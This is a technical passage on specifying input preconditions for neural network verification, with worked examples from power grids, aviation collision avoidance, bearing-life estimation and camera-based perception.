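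The smallest test system has nine buses, three generators and a wind farm. One load varies between 0 and 200 megawatts and the wind farm between 0 and 300. The network receives four numbers, each rescaled to between 0 and 1: the output of generators 2 and 3, the variable load and the wind power. It does not receive the output of generator 1, which makes up whatever difference remains between supply and demand. The researchers could still limit that output through the power balance,

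P_min ≤ L₁ + L₂ + L₃ − G₂ − G₃ − W ≤ P_max,

where the L terms are loads, the G terms are generator outputs, W is the wind power, and P_min and P_max are the limits of generator 1. Four separate ranges would permit combinations that force generator 1 outside these limits. The balance is a linear relation, so it fits directly into the mixed-integer encoding described earlier.

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis trained a network with three hidden layers of 50 ReLUs on simulated operating points, and it classified 98.3% of the test points correctly. They then retrained it with 80% of its weights fixed at zero, which lowered the accuracy to 97.8% but made verification much faster. For each network, they computed the smallest distance ε from a reference point at which the classification changes. Every point closer than ε provably has the same classification as the reference point. They measured distance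 by the largest change in any single input, so an ε of 30% allows all four inputs to change by up to 30% of their ranges.

They also asked how much wind power the grid could accept before the network classified every operating point as unsafe. Conventional optimisation put the true limit at 92.5% of the wind farm's capacity, or 277.5 megawatts. Without the balance condition, the limits for the two networks were 97.4% and 99.12%. The solver had found points with the load and the other generation at zero and the wind near its maximum. At these points, generator 1 would have had to absorb the surplus power, which its limits do not allow. With the balance condition, the results fell to 90.3% and 89.0%. The networks therefore reject some safe operating points with high wind, although without the condition they had appeared to accept unsafe ones.

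If a guarantee must hold at every point in a region, including physically impossible points makes the guaranteed region too small. The nine-bus grid is unsafe at maximum generation and load, and no safe point lies within 53.7% of that reference point. Adding the balance condition enlarged the region that the networks provably classified as unsafe, bringing it closer to this true value. On a system with 162 buses and 17 inputs, where the reference point was zero generation, the condition raised the guaranteed distance from 59.4% to 65.2%, compared with a true value of 66.2%. The solver took 22 seconds for the network with few nonzero weights, but found no answer within 50 minutes for the network with all its weights.

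The balance condition made no difference around the point where generation and load are lowest. There the sparse network provably classified everything within 32.7% as safe, although the researchers had found unsafe operating points at 31.7% by sampling. The proof is correct, but it covers only the network's output, not whether the grid is safe. Sampling can also miss closer unsafe points, so the safe region may be even smaller.

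All these results come from simulated data on standard test systems. The two cases above also use the direct-current approximation, which ignores the power that lines lose as heat. For a real grid, an engineer would have to widen the balance condition, as with the gauge error in the tank. If losses can reach 5 megawatts, the precondition should also allow combinations for which the formula puts generator 1 up to 5 megawatts below its minimum, because supplying the losses can raise its actual output to that minimum.

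In a more detailed 162-bus study with alternating current and 29 inputs, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis used linear inequalities to exclude points at which no safe operation exists. This ruled out all but 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the volume of the input box and helped them collect enough safe examples for training. The inequalities would be a poor precondition, however, because an unsafe operating point is not necessarily impossible. A grid can enter an unsafe state when demand surges or equipment fails, which is when operators most need the classifier's warning.

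Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis remark that inputs violating the limits of generator 1 could go straight into the "unsafe" category. If a simple rule does this before the network runs, the network never receives such inputs. The precondition then holds by design, but the engineers also have to verify the rule.

### When a corner of the box is impossible

In ml4acopf, the verification competition's power grid benchmark, networks predict how to run an alternating-current grid for given loads. The input condition lets each load vary within its own range, which does not exactly match how real loads behave.

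An alternating-current load draws active power, which does useful work, and reactive power, which flows back and forth between the load and the grid. In many machines the two rise and fall together. Suppose a factory's reactive power is always 0.3 times its active power, and it normally draws 100 megawatts and 30 megavars. A precondition that lets each vary separately by 10% allows a rectangle of inputs from 90 to 110 megawatts and from 27 to 33 megavars. The factory can only operate on the diagonal from (90, 27) to (110, 33), so the rectangle includes inputs it never produces, such as the corner (110, 27), where the ratio is 0.245.

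A proof for the whole rectangle would still cover the diagonal, but the verifier may fail to find one because of the corner.

A counterexample at (110, 27) is harder to handle. It satisfies the written precondition, so it counts as correct under the competition rules that Ladner and colleagues describe, but it is irrelevant to the factory. The engineer still can't declare the network safe, because a verifier usually stops at the first counterexample it finds, and another may lie on the diagonal. The engineer has to add the relation between active power P and reactive power Q and run the verifier again. If the ratio of the real equipment drifts between 0.28 and 0.32, the relation should be 0.28P ≤ Q ≤ 0.32P, because requiring Q = 0.3P would exclude loads that do occur.

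Other corners are unlikely but possible. If a precondition lets the loads of 20 towns each vary by 10%, one of its corners has ten towns at their maximum and ten at their minimum. Neighbouring towns share the same weather, so this may never have happened, but a local holiday or a power cut could bring the grid close to it. Historical correlations alone don't justify leaving that corner out of a guarantee meant to cover every possible input.

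### How aviation documents the operating region

Aircraft manufacturers must record their limits in a form a regulator can review. The second issue of EASA's *Concept Paper* (2024) sets out objectives for machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. EASA calls the objectives usable but not yet "definitive or detailed guidance". They indicate what EASA expects of applicants before formal rules exist.

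EASA separates the operational domain, which describes the conditions for the whole system, from the operational design domain (ODD), which applies to the part containing the learned model. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) quotes the relevant objectives, which require the applicant to document the operational domain and any limitations and assumptions, then define the ODD's parameters and trace them back to the operational domain. The paper adds that the ODD must give each parameter's distribution as well as its range, because any statistical claim about unseen data assumes that the data follow the training distribution. A verifier ignores these distributions, as explained earlier, so the ODD contains more than a precondition needs.

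A document that gives only a separate range for each input would include impossible combinations. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a learned model used during take-off. Its inputs are altitude and Mach number, the ratio of the aircraft's speed to the speed of sound. The component containing the model has to work from Mach 0 to 0.4 and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. But an aircraft cannot be at Mach 0 at 15,000 feet, since no runway lies that high. The component's region is therefore an irregular pentagon that leaves out this combination. The engineers also have too little data from below sea level, so they give the model itself a smaller region that starts at 0 feet.

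Kaakai and colleagues sort the data a model may encounter by where they lie relative to its ODD. The examples in the table refer to the smaller region.

| Category | Meaning | Example from the take-off model |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the region | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at sea level |
| Feasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits, in a combination that can occur | Mach 0.4 at sea level |
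| Infeasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits, in a combination that cannot occur | Mach 0 at 15,000 ft |
| Outlier | Outside the region | Mach 0.4 at −1,300 ft |
| Inlier | Inside the region only because of a processing error | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft, recorded as 2,000 ft |
| Novelty | Inside the region only because the description lacks a parameter | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft in warmer air than the training data |

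The same data point can fall into different categories for different parts of the system. The point at −1,300 feet, for example, is an outlier for the model but a feasible corner case for the component that contains the model. That component must therefore accept the input but keep it from reaching the model, perhaps by passing it to conventional software.

Werner and colleagues derive input limits for a vertical collision avoidance network in a system called PYCASX. The system's operational design domain (ODD) allows altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet and vertical rates of up to 5,000 feet per minute, up or down. The network does not need either aircraft's absolute altitude, so the researchers use the difference between the two instead. At the maximum vertical rate, each aircraft can climb or descend 5,000 feet in 60 seconds, the longest warning time. Two aircraft that start more than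 10,000 feet apart vertically therefore cannot meet within that time, so the ODD limits relative altitude to between −10,000 and 10,000 feet.

Some of the other entries are optimistic. Werner and colleagues set the GPS error to zero because GPS is accurate and only uncommon events such as solar storms cause larger errors at high altitude. They also set the pilot's reaction time to zero, in line with earlier research. At the maximum closing rate of 10,000 feet per minute, a pilot who takes 5 seconds to react loses 833 feet of separation. These values may suit a demonstration, but a proof that relies on them would need a wider precondition to cover a real flight.

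Werner and colleagues acknowledge that their table format also can't express a condition that involves several parameters or develops over time, so it permits every combination of the listed ranges. With 6 seconds left, for example, two aircraft can close a gap of at most 1,000 feet, but the table still allows a gap of 10,000 feet. The tank's limit on successive readings would not fit into the table either. The researchers suggest translating such documents into a formal language that a solver can check.

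Werner and colleagues' domain for the horizontal network has 16 attributes, while an earlier one from MLEAP, an EASA research project, has six. They consider the shorter list insufficient because it would admit helicopters and does not cover how fast an aircraft can turn. Most of the additional attributes do not belong in a verifier's precondition, however, because the network has no input for conditions such as "the other aircraft is an aeroplane" or "the pilot follows the advice immediately". These conditions belong among the assumptions that connect a proof about the model to a claim about the aircraft, and somebody has to check them by other means.

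### Dividing the region into cells

EASA also lists "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set" as an anticipated way to meet one of its objectives. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) measure this coverage in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* by dividing the parameter space into cells. Coverage is the number of cells containing at least one test divided by the number of required cells, and only a result of 1 counts as complete.

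The number of cells grows quickly with the number of parameters, so the researchers try to reduce it before counting. They combine parameters that describe similar conditions, such as the type and intensity of precipitation. Then they look for dependencies between the remaining parameters. They use dependencies that follow from physical laws to remove cells. A dependency that is only a statistical pattern in the data identifies improbable cells, and removing those would require the certification authority's consent.

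Their case study concerns VerticalCAS, another vertical collision avoidance system. Five variables describe an encounter: the relative altitude, the vertical rate of each aircraft, the time until they are closest, and the previous advisory. Dividing these into 100, 32, 32, 60 and 9 parts respectively gives 55,296,000 cells. The researchers fix the intruder's vertical rate because the intruder flies level in all their scenarios, and they ignore the previous advisory because it does not describe the geometry of the encounter. This leaves 192,000 cells, each covering 30 feet of relative altitude, 200 feet per minute of vertical rate and 1 second.

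They then limit the relative altitude according to the time τ that remains. A near mid-air collision means a vertical separation of less than 100 feet, and the aircraft using the system can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, or 53.3 feet per second. The largest relative altitude, in feet, from which a near collision is still possible is therefore

h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3τ), with τ in seconds.

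With 10 seconds left, for example, only relative altitudes up to 633 feet matter. With about 26 seconds left, the formula gives 1,500 feet, the limit of the ODD. The bound depends heavily on the intruder flying level. If the intruder can also climb or descend at 3,200 feet per minute, the maximum closing rate doubles and the limit at 10 seconds becomes 1,167 feet.

Stefani and colleagues also remove encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically. Together the two rules reduce the 192,000 cells by 60.2% to 76,416. The researchers had 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations, which reached 6,455 of the original cells and 2,001 of the remaining ones, so coverage fell from 3.36% to 2.62%. They had not designed those simulations for coverage. The method also lists the 74,415 cells that still need a test.

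The rule about diverging aircraft appears to discard some safety-relevant combinations, although the researchers claim that their reduction discards none. Suppose an aircraft is 50 feet below an intruder and descending at 300 feet per minute, and the two will be closest in 5 seconds. The aircraft descends another 25 feet in that time, so the two pass 75 feet apart, which is a near mid-air collision by the researchers' threshold. The rule should remove a diverging encounter only if the separation will exceed 100 feet by the time the aircraft are closest.

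The reduced set would also be the wrong precondition for a proof. The simulations reached 6,455 cells, of which the researchers removed 4,454, so encounters in these removed cells evidently can happen. The researchers judged them unimportant for testing, but the network still receives them as inputs, and bad advice could turn two diverging aircraft back toward each other. Ignoring the previous advisory creates a similar gap. In ACAS Xu, the previous advisory helps decide which network runs, so testing one network in a cell would not test the others.

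Complete coverage would show only that each cell had been tested at least once. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that this does not show correct behaviour within the cell. A verifier could go further by treating each cell as a small box and trying to prove the postcondition for every point in it. The list of cells would then show which parts of the region have a proof, which have a counterexample and which remain undecided.

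### The cost of drawing the region too wide or too narrow

For the tank, the effect of overestimating the change between readings is easy to calculate. If d is the largest possible change and H is the highest possible reading, f can reach 2d + H − 8, so every additional 0.1 metres in d adds 0.2 to the largest pump command. If the motor tolerates commands up to 4, the engineer could allow for a change of 0.975 metres at H = 10.05 and would not need to know the inlet's capacity precisely. A motor that tolerates only 3 leaves no room for such uncertainty. No simple formula exists for a large network, but an engineer can run the verifier on regions of several widths to see where the proof begins to fail.

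A model may also perform better and more stably if its training data extend beyond the conditions in which the system will operate, as Werner and colleagues note. Kaakai and colleagues likewise allow the model's ODD to exceed the system's operational domain to improve robustness. However, the extra data take time and money to obtain, and when a network has limited capacity, requiring it to perform well on impossible inputs may reduce its accuracy on real ones.

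A region that is too narrow may go unnoticed until the machine is in use. In the take-off example, the limit of Mach 0.4 suits many aircraft, but heavy cargo aircraft can exceed it. If the designers did not intend to exclude cargo aircraft, a requirement is missing and the limit should be, say, Mach 0.5. The system can detect this mistake because it measures the Mach number and can compare it with the limit.

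A monitor cannot detect a missing parameter by checking input ranges. The take-off model's only inputs are altitude and Mach number. In air warmer than that of the training data, an aircraft at Mach 0.3 and 14,000 feet receives the response meant for Mach 0.225, although both inputs lie within their permitted ranges. Kaakai and colleagues point out that a monitor may be unable to recognise such a case, because engineers who knew how to detect it would already have included temperature. Sometimes the wrong response falls outside the permitted output range, which reveals the problem. Otherwise, the designers depend on having identified the right parameters.

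Engineers can also make a region too narrow when they try to fix a failed proof. The verifier returns a counterexample, an engineer decides that it looks unrealistic and adds an inequality to exclude it, and the process repeats until the proof succeeds. The resulting precondition may reflect the network's weaknesses more than the machine's limits. To prevent this, the engineer can require a physical reason for each inequality, such as the capacity of a pipe or the range of a generator, and check the finished precondition against recorded data. If a recorded input violates the precondition, either the region is too narrow or a sensor failed. However, recorded data cannot prove that future inputs will satisfy the precondition.

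## How are patterns over time constrained?

The tank's network compares two readings, but many networks receive a longer window of successive readings from one or more sensors, so that they can respond to a trend as well as a level. Giving a range for each reading describes such a window even less well than it described the pair. If the tank's level changes by at most 0.5 metres between readings, each reading after the first must lie in an interval at most 1 metre long, out of the gauge's 10 metres. The windows of 20 readings that respect this limit therefore fill at most one part in 10¹⁹ of the box defined by the ranges. A verifier that receives only the ranges must also check the rest of the box, including windows in which the tank alternates between full and empty.

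### Limits on change, wear, noise and missing readings

Let xₜ be reading t of one sensor, with t running from 1 to T. If the gauge is exact and the measured quantity changes by at most r between readings, the condition is

|xₜ₊₁ − xₜ| ≤ r for t = 1, …, T − 1.

A gauge error of up to e raises the limit to r + 2e, which is how the tank's 0.5 metres became 0.6. Over a long window, however, a limit on neighbouring readings alone is too loose. It allows the readings to rise by 6 metres in ten intervals, although the water can rise by only 5 and the two errors add at most 0.1. The tight condition applies to every pair of readings:

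|xⱼ − xᵢ| ≤ (j − i)·r + 2e for all i < j.

Wear gives a one-sided limit. A worn metal surface does not grow back, so the true wear wₜ never falls. A sensor that measures wear with an error of up to e can still report a fall, but never one of more than 2e, however far apart the readings are:

xⱼ ≥ xᵢ − 2e for all i < j.

An engineer who wrote this only for neighbouring readings would admit bearings that heal. With e = 0.1, the readings could sink by 0.2 at every step, or 3.8 units over a window of 20. Writing it for all pairs takes 190 inequalities. It is often simpler to describe the machine and the sensor separately, with the wear as an extra set of unknowns:

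wₜ ≤ wₜ₊₁ and |xₜ − wₜ| ≤ e.

This version admits exactly the same readings with 59 linear inequalities, and a mixed-integer solver can treat the unknown wₜ like any other variables.

Missing readings need a switch dₜ, which is 1 if reading t fails to arrive and 0 if it arrives. A limit of k missing readings among any m in succession is then

dₜ + dₜ₊₁ + … + dₜ₊ₘ₋₁ ≤ k for every t from 1 to T − m + 1.

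The precondition also has to specify what the software substitutes for a missing reading. If the software repeats the last value, then xₜ = xₜ₋₁ whenever dₜ = 1, and the next reading that arrives can differ from the value before it by up to 2r instead of r. Each pattern of missing readings gives a different set of windows, so the precondition becomes a union of these sets. A window of 20 readings has 431 possible patterns if at most one reading in any five can go missing, compared with 2²⁰ (about a million) if there is no limit.

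These limits hold only while the physical reasons for them still apply. When a mechanic replaces a bearing, the wear drops to zero, and a window that spans the replacement violates the precondition even though nothing is wrong. The software therefore has to clear the window after each replacement.

### A notation for "always" and "within three readings"

Signal temporal logic, which Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004, is a compact notation for such conditions. It starts from inequalities on a signal at one moment and combines them using "and", "or", "not" and operators with time limits. G_[a,b] φ means that φ holds at every moment from a to b steps ahead, and F_[a,b] φ means that φ holds at one or more of those moments.

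Suppose the tank has a relief valve that brings the level back to 9 metres or below within three readings of any reading above 9. For a window of six readings, numbered 0 to 5, the condition is

G_[0,2] (x > 9 → F_[1,3] x ≤ 9).

The outer operator stops at reading 2, because the three readings after a later start would run past the end of the window. So the formula does not limit a rise above 9 metres that begins at reading 4.

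The logic also assigns each window a number, usually called its robustness, that measures by how much the window satisfies or violates the formula. For x ≤ 9, the number is 9 − x. "And" and "always" take the smallest of the numbers they combine, while "or" and "eventually" take the largest. "If A then B" means "not A, or B", so it takes the larger of the numbers for "not A" and B. The calculation below uses the readings 8.7, 9.1, 9.4, 9.2, 8.8 and 8.6.

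| Start t | 9 − xₜ | Largest value of 9 − x over the next three readings | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| 1 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The smallest entry in the last column is 0.2, so the window satisfies the formula with a margin of 0.2 metres. The window would still satisfy the formula if every reading were wrong by slightly less than 0.2 metres. If the fifth reading were 9.1 instead of 8.8, the margin would be −0.1 and the window would violate the precondition.

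A rate limit applies to the difference between two readings, so errors of 0.05 in opposite directions use up a margin of 0.1. In a formula that combines vibration and temperature, switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit may change which signal has the smallest margin, so the engineer has to put the signals on a common scale first.

A verifier does not need built-in support for the logic, because over a finite window "always" becomes a list of inequalities that must all hold and "eventually" becomes a list of alternatives. The formula above has four alternatives at each of three starting points, or 64 combinations. For 40 readings there would be 4³⁷, so a solver has to represent the choices as on/off variables instead of listing every combination. The engineer can write the formula from knowledge of the valve, as here, or have a program learn one from simulations.

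### A network that estimates the life of a bearing

In *Benchmark*, Kirov and Rollini (2024) published a network from the aircraft equipment manufacturer Collins Aerospace that has become a standard test for verifiers. The network estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical parts, such as bearings, from a window of sensor data. With a good estimate, an airline can replace a bearing when its condition requires it rather than on a fixed schedule. The estimate is for maintenance on the ground, though Collins also envisions using it to inform pilots in flight.

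The network has three versions, with 60,000 to 262,000 parameters and 400 to 800 inputs. For example, 20 signals recorded at 20 moments would make 400 inputs. All three versions are convolutional, applying the same small set of weights at successive positions in the window, and Collins trained them on the same recordings of parts degrading in flight. Collins entered them in the 2022 verification competition, and *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) describes three kinds of property for them.

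Stability properties start from a recorded window x̂ in the test data. They let between 2 and 16 of its inputs change by 5 to 40% and hold the others at their recorded values. If S is the set of changed inputs, δᵢ the permitted change in input i and ε the largest acceptable change in the estimate, such a property has the form

|xᵢ − x̂ᵢ| ≤ δᵢ for i in S, and xᵢ = x̂ᵢ for all other i ⇒ |f(x) − f(x̂)| ≤ ε.

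The physical reason for the property is that sensors are noisy and bearings wear slowly, so a few odd readings do not mean that the bearing has lost half its life. But the precondition lets each odd reading vary independently. Suppose an indicator stays at 10 throughout the recorded window and 16 successive readings may each vary by 40%, which permits the sequence 6, 14, 6, 14 and so on. If wear and noise together cannot move the indicator by more than 1 between readings, less than a billionth of the permitted region, by volume, is physically possible. The precondition is too narrow in another respect, because ordinary noise disturbs all 400 inputs at once and the property holds at least 384 of them fixed.

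Monotonicity properties rest on the accumulation of damage. If an indicator of wear is higher than in the recorded window, the estimated life should not be longer. The benchmark considers shifts of 5 to 20% from a recorded window. In its simplest form, with C as the set of inputs that belong to one indicator, such a property is

x̂ᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ x̂ᵢ + δᵢ for i in C, and xᵢ = x̂ᵢ for all other i ⇒ f(x) ≤ f(x̂).

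A verifier can check this property on a single run of the network, because f(x̂) is a number that the engineer computes beforehand. The general monotonicity condition described earlier needed two copies of the network, but this property is weaker because it compares each shifted window only with the recorded one. Suppose the estimate is 500 hours for the recorded window, 400 hours after a shift of 5% and 450 hours after a shift of 10%. Both shifted windows satisfy the property, yet the estimate rises from 400 to 450 hours as the bearing gets worse.

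This precondition also allows windows that cannot occur. If several indicators come from the same vibration signal, one can hardly rise by 20% while the others stay exactly the same. A higher indicator also does not always mean more wear. A heavier load can raise vibration in a healthy bearing, and vibration can fall for a while as the rolling balls smooth the edges of a fresh pit.

Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024) point out in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* that the word "monotonic" can also cause confusion. It can describe how an indicator's values change within a window, which is a condition on the input, or how the indicator affects the estimate, which is a condition on the network. A window in which wear rises steadily meets the first condition whatever the network outputs.

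Some designers try to make such a property follow from the model's structure. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) describes a jet engine model that applies a few hundred if-then rules to 13 inputs. Its damage estimate is monotone if the model computes damage as a cumulative sum. The researchers ran no solver and claim no finished proof. They also note that the model's end-of-life rule cannot cover a failure that its rules never register.

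If-then properties do not depend on a recorded window. They give ranges for the inputs and require the estimate to lie in an expected range. The justification is engineering knowledge, for instance that a bearing with low vibration throughout the window still has most of its life ahead. Inside the ranges, though, the readings may come in any order. Consider a toy estimator that takes two readings of wear and returns hours:

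f(x₁, x₂) = 800 − 100x₂ − 50(x₂ − x₁).

The claim is that readings between 2 and 4 give an estimate between 300 and 600 hours. It fails at x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 2, where f = 700, because the estimator gives a higher estimate when wear falls between readings. With the added condition x₂ ≥ x₁, the claim is true. If each reading can err by 0.1, the condition must be weakened to x₂ ≥ x₁ − 0.2 and the estimate can reach 610, so the engineer has to raise the upper limit by 10 hours. Narrowing the ranges would also limit how much an impossible drop in wear can raise the estimate, but the property would then cover fewer bearings.

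In the 2026 competition, the benchmark had 62 instances and a total time limit of six hours. Ladner and colleagues report that seven tools solved every instance, proving 45 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 17. These instances are no longer hard, since even nnenum, which ranked eleventh of 13 overall, solved them all. CORA proved the same 45 properties but found no counterexamples. SobolBox, which relies on sampling, found all 17 counterexamples but reported only one property as proved.

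It is much less clear how many of the 17 counterexamples should worry an airline. The published results do not separate stability from monotonicity or if-then properties. The benchmark is also written in VNN-LIB 1.0, which cannot express a linear relation between inputs, so its preconditions contain no rate limit and no condition that wear rises within the window. Somebody would have to check whether a bearing could produce the inputs in each counterexample. Version 2.0 would let the benchmark's creators add both conditions directly, and some of the properties that now have counterexamples might then be proved.

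### From sampled windows to the operating region

Collins wants the estimator to be stable for every window that a bearing can produce, not only the recorded ones. Kirov and colleagues call this a global property. They replaced it with a representative set of local properties, each at one point in the test data. They then wrote these as linear constraints and gave them to an existing verifier.

To settle more cases, the researchers developed a two-step method that combines abstract interpretation, which includes the interval method, with a search for counterexamples by simulation. If neither settles a property, it remains open. They report that their numerical results confirm that the approach is applicable.

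EASA and Collins used the same application as the industrial example in their joint project *Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA), which reported in April 2023. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, formal methods and supporting statistics gave concrete evidence on data quality, stability, robustness and intended behaviour. EASA also concludes that the tools need further development before they can handle models with many inputs.

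When does the replacement of a global property by local ones work? Suppose a verifier has proved, around every test window, that changing any or all inputs by up to δ changes the estimate by at most ε. Suppose also that every real window x differs from some test window x̂ by at most δ/2 in each input. If noise then moves x by up to δ/2, the result x′ is still within δ of x̂. Both estimates are within ε of f(x̂), so

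|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ |f(x) − f(x̂)| + |f(x̂) − f(x′)| ≤ 2ε.

The local proofs therefore establish stability everywhere, with half the permitted noise and twice the tolerance. But both assumptions are hard to satisfy. The benchmark's stability properties do not satisfy the first, because each varies at most 16 of the 400 inputs. Each property therefore covers a region with no volume in the input space, and a finite number of such regions cannot cover all the windows in which every reading is noisy.

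The second assumption is about bearings, so no verifier can check it. If all 400 inputs could vary independently, no test set could meet it. When each input runs from 0 to 1, a box that lets every input vary by 0.2 either way fills 0.4⁴⁰⁰ of the space, or about one part in 10¹⁵⁹. Real windows are much less varied. If the amount of wear, its rate, the load and the shaft speed determined everything except the noise, ten values of each would give 10,000 combinations, few enough to record or simulate. Someone who knows bearings would have to judge whether four quantities are enough, and that judgment would still be an assumption that later data could refute.

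In a footnote, Kirov and colleagues say that a fuller study of the step from global to local properties would need empirical evidence and mathematical bounds on the approximation, which they leave to future work. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), their colleague Cofer lists methods that could help. One is to compute the lower-dimensional surface near which real data concentrate and test along it. Another is to use the network's gradients to bound how much its output can change between data points. For example, if the estimate changes by at most 1,000 hours per unit of input and every real window lies within 0.02 of a test window, the estimates for the two windows differ by at most 20 hours. At a distance of 0.3, the bound is 300 hours, which is of little use for maintenance.

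*Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis* (2023) also uses "global" in a weaker sense, for robustness over 100 consecutive time steps in networks that estimate battery charge and the remaining life of turbines. Each input to the turbine network is a window of 17 features at 30 moments, or 510 numbers. A hundred consecutive windows from one engine overlap heavily and may all show the same stage of wear, so they cover much less than the engine's operating region.

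Proofs that cover a whole region exist for systems with few variables. The cersyve benchmark in the 2026 competition checks safety certificates for controllers over their entire bounded state space, which has two to six dimensions. Three tools solved all 12 instances, proving 6 and finding counterexamples for the other 6. Cofer expects certification of neural networks in critical functions to begin with a small number of sensor inputs, each with a minimum and a maximum. The bearing network has too many inputs for that approach.

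A set of local proofs can also support a statistical claim. If a local property holds around 300 windows drawn independently from those the system will encounter, we can be 95% confident that it holds around at least 99% of such windows, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is just under 0.05. However, windows from the same bearing are not independent. If the 300 windows come from three bearings, a cautious engineer would count only three observations, which show with the same confidence that the property holds for at least 37% of bearings. Recording more bearings would strengthen the claim far more than cutting more windows from the same recordings. Collins is also trying to avoid statistical confidence levels altogether. *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière) presents a formal method for bounding a model's error on unseen data.

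Counterexamples are easier to interpret. If the estimate is unstable around even one window that a bearing can produce, the global property is false, no matter how many local proofs have succeeded.

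## What if the input is an image?

Unlike a water level or a vertical speed, a single pixel means nothing by itself. Suppose a camera on an aircraft's wing films the runway during taxiing, and an engineer wants a guarantee for the condition "the runway is in view, with its centreline 2 metres to the left". A verifier needs this condition written as inequalities on pixel brightness, and nobody knows how to write them.

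A very simple camera might have 8 rows of 16 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and show the centreline as a vertical white stripe one pixel wide. The stripe can be in any of the 16 columns, depending on where the aircraft is, so every pixel is bright in some permitted images and dark in others. Setting limits on each pixel separately therefore excludes nothing. A union of 16 boxes, one for each column, is more restrictive. In each box, the pixels of that column lie between 0.6 and 1 and all others between 0 and 0.4. Together the boxes fill about 2 parts in 10⁵⁰ of the full range of images, and most of the rest is static that no camera would record. But the union is useless on a real runway, because a shadow, a skid mark or a gap between two dashes of the centreline would put the image outside all the boxes.

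Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) argue in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* that the difficulty is fundamental. If engineers could describe every possible stop sign in pixels, they could program a detector from that description and would not need machine learning. Researchers have therefore turned to helper models, either additional networks or geometric formulas, that connect images with the condition.

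### Recognising the condition with a second network

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, studied a network from the carmaker Audi that reads camera images and computes the next point a car should drive to and the car's orientation there. They wanted to prove that the network never suggests steering to the far left when the road bends to the right. When they let every pixel vary over its full range, the verifier always returned counterexamples that experts rejected as unrealistic, such as images without texture.

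1. People label the training images according to whether the road bends to the right.
2. The engineers train a small network h to reproduce these labels. Its inputs are the values of the neurons in a late layer of Audi's network, not the pixels.
3. They run the training images through Audi's network and record the lowest and highest value of each neuron in that layer.
4. A verifier searches the recorded ranges for neuron values at which h reports a right bend and the remaining layers suggest the far left.

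Let a(x) be the late-layer values for image x, B the recorded bounds and r the remaining layers, so that f(x) = r(a(x)). The verifier then has to prove that

for all a: a ∈ B and h(a) = 1 ⇒ r(a) satisfies Q.

The verifier can skip all the earlier layers, which matters because such networks can have millions of neurons. However, B may contain combinations of neuron values that no image produces. Separate ranges for each neuron were often too loose, so the researchers sometimes also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring neurons. Bounding these differences is the same kind of constraint as the limit on successive tank readings.

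The proof covers an image if the late-layer values it produces lie in B and h classifies it as showing a right bend. A monitor can check the bounds during operation, but nothing checks whether h is correct. Cheng and colleagues therefore assume that an h that classifies all the training images correctly also classifies every other image correctly. This assumption is very strong, and they also consider the case without it. Let γ be the probability that an image shows a right bend but h does not classify it as one. The proof does not cover these images, so they claim a guarantee with probability 1 − γ, provided that the network's output is safe on any training images that h misclassifies in this way.

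That probability can make the guarantee sound stronger than it is. If 5% of all images show a right bend and h misses a tenth of them, γ is 0.5% and the guarantee holds with a probability of 99.5%, even though the proof leaves out 10% of the images that show a right bend.

Using the recorded bounds, Cheng and colleagues proved some properties of this kind, including that the network never suggests the far left in a right bend. They could not prove that it never suggests going straight there, and they suspect the cause is a limitation of Audi's network. The training data came from one section of the German A9 motorway, in varying weather and from different lanes, so the bounds describe that road.

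For some conditions, the researchers could not train a useful h. When they tried to recognise vehicles in adjacent lanes, the classifier did little better than chance. They attribute this to the network discarding information that its output does not depend on. A late layer used to choose a path may no longer contain information about neighbouring vehicles, in which case the engineer cannot use them in a precondition.

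Xie and colleagues avoid this problem by training a separate network g that reads the image itself. They call g a specification network. Their example is a car that must slow down at stop signs:

for all x: g(x) = "yes" ⇒ f(x) = "decelerate".

A verifier can treat f and g as one large network with a shared input, so existing tools can handle the query. The researchers built a prototype on the verifier Marabou and tested it with networks for German traffic signs and handwritten digits. They report that it verified various such properties and returned informative counterexamples when a proof failed.

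A successful proof is useful even if g makes mistakes. Since f slows down whenever g detects a sign, f can fail at a real stop sign only if g misses it. If g misses one real sign in 1,000, f fails at no more than one in 1,000. The engineers can therefore measure g's miss rate on a large set of photographs and use it as an upper bound on f's failure rate, as long as the photographs resemble what the car will encounter.

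The worst case is a sign that both networks miss. If both were trained on summer photographs, for instance, both may fail to recognise a sign covered in snow, and the proof would then succeed although the car drives on. Xie and colleagues therefore want g to be trained on different data from f, and preferably to have a different architecture. They suggest that companies could share specification networks in public repositories, or that regulators and testing bodies such as Germany's TÜV could supply them. A car manufacturer would then have less opportunity to choose a g that happens to agree with its own network.

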